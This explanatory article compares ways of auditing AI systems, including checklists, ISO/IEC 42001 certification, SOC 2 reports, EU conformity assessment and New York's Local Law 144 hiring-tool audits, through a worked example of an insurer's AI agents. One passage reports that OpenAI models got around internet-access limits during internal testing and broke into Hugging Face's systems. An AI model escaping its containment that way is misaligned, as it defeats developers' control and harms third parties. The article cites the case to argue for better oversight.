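# Auditing AI Systems at Scale, Compared with Checklists and Certification

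## What an AI audit is and what it means to audit at scale

An AI audit is a structured examination of evidence to decide whether a claim about an AI system, or the company behind it, meets stated criteria. The claim may be narrow (a hiring tool selects men and women at similar rates) or broad (a developer follows its own safety policy). Customers, investors, insurers and regulators want audits because they can rarely check such claims themselves, as the systems are complex and many details are confidential. A company reporting on its own product also has an incentive to report favorably.

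Much existing AI auditing follows two older methods. A checklist audit works through a fixed list of questions or steps, which the audited company (the auditee) answers mostly with documents. Certification ends in a formal statement, valid for a set period, that a company or product meets a standard. Both suit things that change slowly. AI systems can change every few weeks, and one company may run hundreds of them, so researchers have proposed other methods: AI systems that test AI systems, statistical sampling, live data from systems in use, technical proofs, and auditors with deep access to AI companies. Whether these methods work better, and what they would cost, is far from clear.

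AI auditing borrowed most of its ideas from financial audit, product testing and security compliance. Financial audit supplied the basic arrangement, in which an outsider checks a company's statements against a public standard and gives an opinion. Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 required directors to give investors audited accounts, and *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) models its procedure for auditing algorithms on financial audit. Product testing contributed the independent laboratory and the approval mark. The EU's AI Act partly follows this model. For some high-risk systems, an independent "notified body" examines the documentation and often tests the system before it goes on sale with a CE mark (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025, *Can AI be Auditable?*). Security compliance supplied lists of controls (safeguards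 such as access limits and activity logs). Security teams later began to monitor those controls continuously because periodic checks could not keep up with attackers, and *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) treats that change as the precedent for AI.

### Claim, criterion, evidence and assurance

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a general handbook for auditors, *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026). It describes an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process in which the auditor gathers objective evidence and judges how far it meets the criteria.

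Suppose an insurer uses an AI agent, a system that can take actions as well as talk, to answer customers' questions about their policies. The insurer's claim is that the agent rarely misstates what a policy covers. "Rarely" is too vague to test, so the audit needs a criterion, such as wrong answers about coverage in at most 1 of every 1,000 conversations. The evidence is any verifiable material that bears on the criterion, in this case a random sample of transcripts that the auditor compares with the policy documents. If the sample is large enough and the error rate low enough, the auditor reports that the agent meets the criterion, which gives a regulator who reads the report some assurance.

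Assurance is the justified confidence that the audit gives to people who rely on the claim. The word "justified" comes from NIST, the US standards agency, whose glossary describes assurance as grounds for such confidence. A customer who trusts the agent because of a badge on the website may not have assurance, because the badge may not justify that trust. Assurance also comes in degrees, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to grade it in audits of the leading AI companies.

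The insurer could also draw and score the sample itself and give the results to the auditor. Lam and colleagues call this indirect verification, and they call it direct assessment when the auditor runs the tests. Their own procedure uses indirect verification, partly because it is efficient in large audits and partly because auditors who run tests may be poor judges of their own testing. They acknowledge that direct assessment may guard better against rubber-stamping. The choice is harder when there are many systems to audit, because the more efficient method also depends more on the auditee's honesty.

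Much of the difficulty in auditing is choosing the criterion to test against. New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent audits of automated hiring tools on a specific measure of bias. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (2025), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, finds that the law produces results that can be compared across companies but is poorly suited to discovering new forms of discrimination. A tool can pass and still discriminate in ways the rule doesn't cover. *Auditing large language models* (2023) argues more broadly that compliance audits alone are unlikely to give adequate assurance for language models, because standards were still missing and one model serves many uses. It proposes adding "risk audits", which are open-ended examinations of how a system works and what could go wrong.

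### Who audits, and what they audit

In an internal audit, an organisation examines itself or pays someone else to examine it. In a customer audit, a buyer examines a supplier, as when the insurer examines the software firm that built its agent. In an independent audit, an outside body such as a certifier or a government agency examines the organisation. ISO calls these first-, second- and third-party audits, respectively.

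Other writers use "second party" and "third party" differently, which causes confusion. In *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a contractor hired by the developer counts as a second party, and only an organisation with no contract with the developer counts as a third. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the hired outsider is an "external" auditor, while third parties include regulators and journalists. The disagreement is about how payment affects an auditor's status. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) raises the possibility that a paid consultant does not provide external oversight, whereas Lam and colleagues accept a fee from the auditee if there are strict safeguards against conflicts of interest. Readers therefore learn little from the claim that a third party audited a system unless they also know who paid the auditor.

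More independent auditors also tend to have less access. Internal auditors have access to code, logs and colleagues, but outsiders have little reason to trust their results and seldom see them. Bogen observes that someone with no tie to the company can speak freely but may lack the technical details needed to check a claim, or any way to tell whether the data the company provides are accurate.

The object of an audit varies too. An AI model is the program that turns inputs into outputs. A deployed system, in the definition of Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, combines one or more models with other components for practical use. At the insurer, the model comes from an AI developer, and the deployed system adds written instructions, a database of policies and permission to open a claim. An audit of the company looks at people and procedures: who approves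 an update, who reads the complaints, what happens after a mistake. (ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI, works at this level.)

If one of these passes an audit, the others may still fail. The model may answer every insurance question in a test correctly while the agent misleads customers because someone connected the agent to last year's policies. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor examines a part and draws a conclusion about the whole.

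Company practices can matter even when no customer is using the system. In 2026, OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to show that third-party evaluators had been missing how developers contain and monitor the models they run in-house. Most evaluators had tested models through an external interface before release, which reveals little about these practices.

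### Evaluation, red-teaming and impact assessment

In *Assessing AI*, Bogen (2025) found that the terms auditing, impact assessment, red-teaming, evaluation and assurance are used interchangeably in some places and quite distinctly in others. The easiest way to tell the activities apart is by what each produces.

| Activity | Question | Result | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | How does the system perform? | A measurement | The agent answers 97% of a set of hard questions correctly |
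| Red-teaming | How can someone make it fail? | A list of failures | A tester poses as a lawyer and gets the agent to promise a payout |
| Impact assessment | Whom could it harm, and how? | A ranked list of possible harms | Customers with poor English may give up on valid claims |
| Audit | Does the claim meet the criterion? | A finding, with the evidence for it | The agent does, or does not, keep wrong answers to 1 in 1,000 conversations |

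An auditor can use test scores, red-team results and impact assessments as evidence, but none of them is an audit by itself. A score of 97% is neither a pass nor a fail until someone has set the criterion. A red team can prove that a failure exists, but its members deliberately look for failures, so their success rate is a poor guide to how often ordinary customers will encounter the same one. An impact assessment, as Lam and colleagues point out, has an open-ended output, while an audit needs a definite outcome that others can act on.

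Bogen explains that some people use "red-teaming" to mean a broad search for unforeseen risks, while others use it to mean a targeted attack on one known weakness. If a law requires only "red-teaming", a company can do whichever is easier and truthfully report that it complied.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "audit" from "assurance" differently. It uses "audit" for a check on a system's outcomes, mostly after release, that aims to find fault. It uses "assurance" for constructive work throughout a system's life that covers the process of building it as well as its outcomes. This distinction, taken from business accounting, fits badly with ISO's usage, since the management systems that ISO's auditors examine consist largely of processes. NIST uses "assurance" to mean confidence rather than an activity, which is also more useful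 for comparing methods because one can then ask how much assurance an audit produced.

### Coverage, cost and reliability

The invented insurer has now grown to 200 AI agents, which handle motor claims, travel policies, cancellations and so on. Each agent handles 5,000 conversations a day, so together they handle one million. The insurer updates each agent every two weeks, which produces 5,200 versions a year (200 agents times 26 updates). Each version handles about 70,000 conversations before the next one replaces it.

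Coverage is the share of systems, versions, situations and kinds of failure that an audit examines. Suppose auditors visit each agent once a year and read 1,000 transcripts each time. They would examine every agent, but fewer than 4% of the versions and about 0.05% of the year's conversations. If they looked only for wrong answers about insurance cover, they would learn nothing about leaks of personal data. The statement "We audit all our agents" would be true but not very informative. Low coverage is not necessarily a fault. ISO expects auditors to work from samples because their time and resources are limited, and says that confidence in their conclusions depends on how well they sample.

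The cost of an audit includes the auditor's fees, the auditee's staff time, computing, and any delay to a release. If reading one transcript takes two minutes, reading all of them would take more than 4,000 people working eight hours every day. Spending one auditor-week on each version would take 100 auditors working every week of the year. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to reduce only some costs, and the total to rise with the level of assurance.

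Reliability is how far one can trust an audit's result. An audit can approve a system that does not meet the criterion, which is a false pass, or report a problem that does not exist, which is a false alarm. Suppose that 2% of the insurer's versions, or 104 a year, break the criterion, and that an audit of every version catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the good ones. There would be about 10 false passes and 255 false alarms a year. Roughly three of every four alarms would be false, even though the audit judges about 95% of all versions correctly. Customers bear most of the harm from false passes, while the insurer's engineers lose time to false alarms and may start to ignore the auditor. A stricter pass mark reduces false passes but usually causes more false alarms.

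Reliability also involves agreement between auditors. ISO wants auditors who work independently of one another to reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances, which Brundage and colleagues call inter-rater reliability. Agreement is easier to measure than correctness, but it is a weaker test because two auditors using the same bad checklist can agree and both be wrong.

### The two pressures of scale

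Lupo and colleagues divide the problem of scale in two. One part, which they call horizontal scale, is the pressure of many fast-changing systems. Each agent in effect needs its own review, and the review goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion that was accurate at the time of the audit may mislead within days or weeks. By the time a three-week audit at the insurer is finished, customers are talking to a different version.

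Last month's finding often still roughly holds after a small update. But somebody has to work out which updates are small, because even a one-line change to an agent's instructions can alter its answers about every policy.

Vertical scale is the pressure of many changing rules and risks. Illinois' SB 315, for example, requires large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to bring in qualified outside evaluators. These rules apply to AI developers, while an insurer has to follow insurance and data protection law, but the effect on an auditor is similar. A new rule can make an earlier pass worthless even if the system hasn't changed, because the auditor never checked what the rule now requires.

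Lupo and colleagues conclude that there are too few auditors, too little time and too little accessible, structured evidence to audit AI systems one project at a time. They base this mainly on a comparison of thirteen published frameworks, which is good evidence of how people design audits but much weaker evidence of how many faults auditors miss in practice. Simple arithmetic still supports their conclusion, because every version must be checked against every criterion. If the insurer must meet 40 criteria, then 5,200 versions a year require 208,000 checks, and each new criterion adds another 5,200.

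## Checklist audits: how they work and what they miss

A checklist audit breaks a broad requirement into questions that someone can answer one at a time. Regulators, standards bodies and expert groups write many of the lists, and an auditor can also write one by splitting a law into separate conditions. In the procedure of Lam and colleagues, the auditor first uses a questionnaire or interviews to learn what the system does. The auditee then submits documents for each criterion, and the auditor forms a provisional view before verifying the documents. Simpler checklist audits rely on the documents without verifying them.

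At the insurer, one item might be "Have you tested the agent for wrong answers about coverage?" The product manager answers yes and attaches a test report from March. The auditor sees that the report exists and marks the item complete. A more careful auditor would ask whether the report covers the version now in use, how many wrong answers the testers found, and whether a second test would give the same result, but the item doesn't require those questions. Once every item has an answer, the auditor issues the completed list with a note of any gaps, and sometimes a score.

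Most of the evidence in a checklist audit is what the auditee has written about itself. Verma and colleagues report that AI developers often regard documentation as time-consuming and optional, especially for training and testing data. An auditor who relies on documents may therefore have little to examine about that data.

### Lists for internal use: ALTAI, SMACTR and the NIST framework

The best EU example of a pure checklist is *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* by the High-Level Expert Group on AI (2020), which the European Commission set up in 2018. The Commission calls ALTAI an "accessible and dynamic checklist". Its questions cover seven requirements, including human oversight, technical robustness, privacy and fairness. Organisations answer the questions themselves, ideally through a team that includes developers, front-line staff, lawyers and managers.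 They may skip questions that seem irrelevant or add their own.

Some of the questions are good. ALTAI asks whether there is a "stop button" or another way to abort an operation safely. Such a control is easy to check for, and its absence is serious. ALTAI also asks whether the organisation has procedures to keep users from relying too much on the system. The insurer could truthfully say yes because its chat window tells customers to check their policy, even if nobody reads the message.

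At the end of the ALTAI assessment, the organisation gets recommendations and a chart of how well it thinks it meets each requirement. According to the Insight Centre's *How to complete ALTAI*, only the organisation can see these results. The expert group does not guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI meets the seven requirements. ALTAI may well help a team think about its own product, but it gives the insurer's customers no assurance. Evidence on how well it works is also thin. Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham's *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence* found that earlier research had mostly looked at specific areas of application.

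*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposes a more demanding internal audit called SMACTR, named after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. In scoping, the auditors review the system's intended use and who it could harm. In mapping, they find out who builds the system and who is affected by it, and begin a list of ways it could fail. They then collect documents, such as descriptions of the training data, and use a checklist to find any that are missing. Next, they test the system themselves, for example with inputs designed to make it fail. Finally, they compare the results with the company's stated principles and write a plan to reduce the risks.

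SMACTR's main advantage over ALTAI is its testing stage, in which auditors try to prove a product manager's "yes" wrong. The audit happens before release, so the company can still change or abandon the product. However, the auditors work for the company, and Kim and colleagues point out that SMACTR's designers applied it to hypothetical systems. It is unknown how often the process would find real faults.

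NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is a voluntary guide that organisations often treat as a checklist, although it says its actions are not one. It has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Each function has a numbered list of outcomes. One outcome, for example, is that the organisation has evaluated fairness and bias and documented the results. An organisation can easily copy the list into a spreadsheet, with a column for "done" and another for a link to a document, and a customer can ask to see it as proof of good practice.

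The NIST framework does not set an audit method. It leaves open how many cases to test, what error rate is acceptable and who should check the results. Two companies that both say they "follow the NIST framework" may therefore have audited their systems very differently. One insurer might test 50 conversations and another 50,000, and both could mark the fairness item as done.

### Local Law 144 and the impact ratio

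New York City's Local Law 144 removes much of this freedom by prescribing a calculation. The law, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. An independent auditor must examine the tool every year for differences by sex and race, and the employer must publish a summary and notify candidates. *Local Law 144 of 2021* (New York City Council, 2021) sets fines of up to $1,500 per violation and counts each day of unlawful use as a separate violation.

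The central figure in the audit is the impact ratio. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines it for tools that select candidates as:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who move forward. Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 120 men and 75 women.

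| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 300 | 75 | 25% | 0.83 |

US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The women's ratio of 0.83 is just above it. Local Law 144 itself sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.4 can publish the figure and keep using the tool. Strictly speaking, the "bias audit" is therefore an evaluation. An employer can fail only by not carrying out the procedure or publishing the results correctly.

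The ratio also leaves out applicants whose sex or race is unknown, though the auditor must report how many there are. The same published table can therefore be consistent with a serious disadvantage for either sex. Suppose another 100 women applied for the job above without stating their sex. If the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 75 out of 400, or about 19%, and their ratio would fall to 0.63. If it advanced them all, women would have the higher rate (44%) and the men's ratio would be 0.69.

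These extremes are unlikely, but missing data are common. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 Local Law 144 audits they could find up to November 2024. Of these, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Where the audits gave the number of applicants with missing data, they calculated bounds like those above. In the extreme case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the applicants with missing data had the same demographic mix as the others, the share was 28%.

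A good ratio for a large group can hide a poor one for a smaller group. In the city's worked example, the tool selects 48% of men and 47% of women, so the women's ratio is 0.98. Splitting the applicants by both sex and race gives 14 groups, and the ratio for Native American women is 0.789. The tool selected seven of the 17 women in that group. If it had selected eight, their ratio would have been 0.90. Because ratios for small groups are this unstable, auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, although they must still report its size and selection rate. The rule is statistically sensible, but it gives the smallest groups the least protection from the audit.

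For tools that give scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, but employers may use a very different cutoff. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, and nine of them are men, the women's impact ratio for interviews is 0.11.

The ratio doesn't show whether the tool chooses suitable people either. A tool that picked applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1 in any large group. Gerchick and colleagues found that some audits used applicant scores from a random number generator. The rules allow "test data" when there are too few real records, but random scores don't show how the tool treats real applicants. Only 16% of the audit reports used any test data. The calculation also leaves out age and disability.

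*Auditing Work* (2024), the main study of the law from the auditors' side, is based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners. Interviewees described software vendors that refused to share data, and one said that an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick records that "would give stellar results". Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which the rules prohibit. One client had no data on gender and assumed a 50/50 split.

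### Who complied, and who checked

A few months after enforcement began, researchers at Cornell University and their partners tested whether job seekers could find the audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and 11 employers had published both.

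The other employers may not have broken the law, since they may not use such a tool or may have decided that theirs is exempt. The rules cover a tool only if it carries more weight than any other factor, overrides other conclusions or is the sole basis for a decision. Employers judge this for themselves, so two companies using the same software can reach different answers. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many of the others were required to, a problem the researchers call "null compliance".

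The students sampled employers that hire Cornell graduates and other large internship providers, so their sample may not represent the whole city. They also could not see notices that an employer sends only after someone applies. Even so, an applicant who searched hard would usually have found nothing.

Only 9 of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, possibly because employers withheld poor results. Several auditors told interviewers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Publishing a poor result could help someone sue the employer for discrimination, which might cost far more than the city's fines. The study could not prove that employers withheld audits because the results were poor.

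Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. Much of the difference from the earlier figure arises because that figure counted individual ratios and this one counts whole audits. A full audit contains 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race and 14 for the combinations), so if 9 in every 386 ratios fell below 0.8 at random, about 42% of full audits would contain at least one. "Almost every ratio is fine" and "about half of audits contain a warning sign" can therefore both be true, and an employer or a critic can cite whichever suits their case.

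The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The city had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The city's reviewers had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

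The city relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city hotline never reached the right department. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better training and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. One side found one problem and the other found 17, a large disagreement given that both had the same documents and the law prescribes most of the calculation.

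### Whether checklists change outcomes

None of these studies shows whether Local Law 144 reduced discrimination. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers cannot tell, because they don't know which employers use the tools or what happened to applicants before the law. More broadly, Kim and colleagues found that most approaches to evaluating AI systems come without evidence that they are usable or effective.

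Researchers studying AI ethics checklists have mostly asked practitioners for their opinions of them. Madaio, Stark and colleagues designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies for *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020). Fairness work at these companies often depended on individuals who cared about it and had little formal support. Practitioners thought a checklist could give these individuals a recognised reason to raise concerns before a release. They also worried that colleagues under pressure to ship would tick the boxes without thinking, and wanted items that prompted discussion and fitted into the team's existing work. These findings are useful for designing checklists, but the study did not measure whether products became fairer.

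The best evidence on measured outcomes comes from surgery. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a study of eight hospitals in eight countries. Surgical teams used a 19-item checklist at three points in each operation, including items such as confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges. The researchers compared 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 after. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate fell from 11% to 7%.

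Ontario then adopted surgical checklists across the province, with much less success. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues compared the outcomes of more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital began using a checklist. Deaths within 30 days fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

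One likely reason is how the hospitals introduced the list. The eight hospitals had local leaders, training and researchers collecting data. Ontario required hospitals to report how often they used the checklist, and they reported using it almost always, but nobody independently observed whether teams carried out each step. A team can complete the form without doing the steps on it. In the 2009 study, the share of patients who received all six basic safety measures the researchers tracked rose from 34% to 57%, which suggests that the list changed what staff did.

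The studies also differed. The 2009 study had no comparison group, so other improvements at the hospitals, or staff taking more care because researchers were watching, may explain part of its result. Its patients already had higher death rates, which left more room for improvement. The Ontario result is compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so it does not show that the checklist was useless. It does make a halving of deaths very unlikely in hospitals like Ontario's.

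AI checklists probably start from a weaker position than either. Surgeons have good evidence that antibiotics given before an incision prevent infections, so a checklist item that makes a team give them on time should help. There is much less evidence that writing an impact assessment or appointing a responsible manager makes an AI system safer. An AI checklist therefore helps only if people carry out the steps and the steps work.

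### What a checklist can and cannot catch

Checklists are still worth using, partly because they are inexpensive. They catch obvious omissions well, such as an insurance agent that nobody can switch off or a complaints inbox that nobody reads. If someone has connected an agent to last year's policies, an item that requires the date of the policy database could reveal the mistake in a minute. A checklist also creates a record. If the product manager says in March that the team tested the agent, and an investigator later finds no test, the investigator has a dated answer and a person to ask about it. Even Local Law 144, despite its faults, produced enough published figures for outsiders to discover what was wrong with them.

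Most of the failures a checklist misses are ones its writers did not anticipate. Suppose the insurer's cancellation agent sends the claims agent a summary of each conversation. A customer asks what cancelling would cost, the cancellation agent reports that the customer has cancelled, and the claims agent rejects a valid claim. Each agent has passed its own checklist, but no item covers the exchange between them. The insurer can add one only after finding the fault some other way.

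A checklist is also poor at detecting weak work behind a correct answer. The test report may exist but cover only easy questions, or the human reviewer may approve every decision without reading it. Asking for more documents helps a little, but people can produce them without doing better work. False answers are even harder to detect, because the person filling in the form often has a reason to hide problems. Even an honest answer may be out of date a month later.

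## Certification: how a certificate is issued and kept

Under certification, an outside body checks an organisation against a published standard, so customers can rely on the result without seeing the evidence. With a checklist, customers have to decide for themselves whether to believe the answers. The main standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures that govern how an organisation develops or uses AI.

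### The chain of trust

ISO writes standards but leaves certification to certifying bodies, such as the American audit firm Schellman or the National Standards Authority of Ireland (NSAI). An accreditation body, such as ANAB in the United States or UKAS in Britain, checks that the certifying body is competent and impartial. The insurer being audited chooses and pays the certifying body. A customer who wants to know whether the insurer manages its AI properly relies on the work of all these organizations, usually after seeing only a certificate or a logo.

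Sigman (2025) explains in *ISO 42001* that an accreditation body reviews a certifying body's procedures and the competence of its audit teams, and watches it audit a client, before accrediting it. The accreditation body repeats this process every year. Some certifying bodies have several accreditations. For example, BSI, the British standards body, has American, Dutch and British ones for ISO/IEC 42001.

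A firm can also sell certificates without accreditation. Sigman, who works for Schellman, recalls that one organisation claimed, before the final draft of the standard was out, to be the first to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. An accredited certificate is more credible, but the accreditation body has watched only a few of the certifying body's audits, and probably not its audit of the insurer.

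Certifying bodies follow two standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to management systems of every kind, forbids them from consulting on management systems and requires that someone other than the auditors decide whether to grant the certificate. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for AI. Certifying bodies must allow enough time for the audit and show that their auditors understand AI systems and their risks. An auditor with a career in information security can check who is able to change an agent's instructions, but may not notice that the questions used to test the agent are all easy.

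NSAI calculates audit time starting from the number of employees involved in the AI life cycle, then adjusts it by percentages for factors such as complex systems, sensitive uses and outside suppliers. Headcount is a reasonable starting point for an audit of how people work, but a poor measure of how much AI there is. If 30 people run the insurer's 200 agents and then add another 100 without hiring anyone, the starting figure stays the same.

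### From scope to certificate

The insurer first decides what its management system will cover. It could include all 200 agents or only those that handle motor claims, and the certificate applies only to what the system covers. The insurer then assesses the risks of its AI and the possible effects on people, and uses the results to choose from 38 controls in an annex to the standard. It lists the chosen controls in a document called the statement of applicability, where it also justifies leaving out the others.

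Tamura (2025), also of Schellman, describes the audit's two stages in *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. In stage 1, the auditors review documents and meet the people responsible for the management system to check whether its design meets the standard. At the insurer, they might notice that the procedure for approving updates covers new agents but not changes to existing agents' instructions. They would report this as an area of concern, which the insurer could fix before stage 2. The stages are typically 4 to 12 weeks apart, and if the gap exceeds six months, the auditors may have to repeat stage 1.

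In stage 2, the auditors check whether people follow the procedures. They interview staff, watch them work and examine records. The insurer's rules might require a test for wrong answers and a second engineer's approval before every update. The insurer makes 5,200 updates a year, too many to examine, so the auditors pick 40 and ask for the test report and approval for each. They also ask an engineer what happens when an agent fails the test. If three of the 40 updates have no test report, the insurer is not following its own procedure. A checklist audit that asked only for the written procedure would miss this.

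The missing reports are a nonconformity, a failure to meet a requirement. The insurer has to correct the failure and remove its cause. Testing the three versions now would correct it, and changing the release software to block any update without a test report would remove the cause. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results. Before granting the certificate, the certifying body must verify that the company has dealt with any major nonconformity, but it can accept a plan for dealing with a minor one. A newly certified company may therefore still have known faults.

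The certificate is valid for three years. The auditors return each year for a surveillance audit, which takes about a third as long as the first audit. The first audit covers all the controls in scope, while a surveillance audit often covers only a sample of them. The certifying body can suspend or withdraw the certificate during the three years. After three years, the insurer needs a full new audit to stay certified.

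Over those three years, the insurer releases 15,600 versions of its agents. The certificate stays valid throughout because it covers the procedure for making changes. This is a sensible way to deal with systems that change every two weeks, because nobody has to certify each update if the procedure reliably stops bad ones. But the auditors mostly check whether people follow the procedure, not whether it stops bad updates.

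### What the certificate covers

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a management system, not the behaviour of any model or agent. The auditors check that the insurer tests its agents, reviews the results and acts on them, but the standard sets no maximum error rate. The insurer could set a target of at most one wrong answer in 50 conversations, meet it and keep its certificate, even though that target allows 20 times as many wrong answers as the earlier criterion of 1 in 1,000. The auditors might object if the insurer's own risk assessment called for a stricter target.

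The standard is general because very different organisations use it. The AI Governance Handbook gives the AI developer Anthropic and Singapore's Changi Airport as examples of certified organisations. Requirements that fit both can hardly specify how a model should answer a question.

Sigman reports growing demand for certification, partly because Microsoft requires it of some suppliers with high-risk uses of AI. This shows that certificates help companies win contracts, but not that they make AI safer. Even if certified companies had fewer faults, the certificate might not be the reason, since companies that already manage AI carefully will find it easier to get one. A convincing study would count the same kinds of faults before and after certification, and compare the change with the change at similar companies that had not applied.

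### SOC 2: an accountant's opinion on controls

Before the insurer bought its agents, it probably asked the software firm for a SOC 2 report, especially if the firm is American. In this type of attestation report, an accounting firm gives a signed opinion on a company's controls. According to the Journal of Accountancy (2026), such reports give a company's customers independent assurance that controls over their data are well designed and work in practice. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security, and the company decides which of the others to include.

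A Type I report gives an accountant's opinion on whether a firm's controls are suitably designed on a particular date. For example, the firm may have a rule to remove employees' access to customer data on the day they leave, and the accountant concludes that the rule, if followed, would keep former employees out of the data. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually six to twelve months according to Fini's *What is the AIUC-1 standard*. The accountant might take 25 employees who left in that period and check when each lost access. If two of them could still log in a week later, the report includes that exception, even if the overall opinion is favourable.

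A SOC 2 report is therefore more informative than a certificate, because the insurer can read what the accountant tested and what went wrong. The report covers only a past period. If that period ended in June and the insurer signs a contract in November, the software firm can provide a letter about the months in between, but the firm writes the letter itself and no accountant has checked it.

For AI, the main problem with a SOC 2 report is what it covers. Sigman notes that SOC 2 has no specific requirements for AI governance, although a company can add AI controls to the examination. A software firm could have an excellent Type II report while its AI agent regularly invents policy terms, because protecting customers' data doesn't ensure that the agent answers their questions correctly.

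In October 2026 the AICPA proposed new SOC 2 criteria for controls, with comments open until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026). In November it proposed changes to the rules on how a company describes its system (O'Bannon, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, 2026). The description determines which systems the accountant's opinion covers.

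### The EU's conformity assessment

ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 are voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems. Before selling such a system, the provider (usually its developer) must show that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. The insurer's customer service agents would probably not count as high-risk, but a system that assesses risks or sets prices for individuals' life or health insurance would.

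Most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, can carry out the assessment themselves. They check their quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, sign a declaration of conformity and add the CE mark. Notified bodies, which are outside assessors approved by national authorities, are mainly involved with products such as medical devices and with biometric systems. EU law may already require outside approval for the products. Providers of biometric systems can assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or similar specifications from the European Commission. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the CE mark, so customers can tell which kind of assessment was done.

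A notified body's certificate lasts up to four years for a stand-alone system and up to five for one that is part of a regulated product. The system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which generally means either a change to its intended purpose or a change that affects its compliance and that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment. A provider that updates its system every two weeks therefore has good reason to describe its planned changes broadly.

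A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested and listed in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence to the contrary. The first such standard for the AI Act is EN 18286, on quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the European standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026 and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. It helps providers of high-risk systems comply with Article 17 of the Act, which requires them to have a quality management system. EN 18286 is part of a broader set of standards that will also cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN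 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). A provider that follows only EN 18286 gets no presumption that its system is accurate or secure.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not bring this presumption either. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the EU's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the ISO standard was not fully aligned with the Act. BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) compares the two in more detail:

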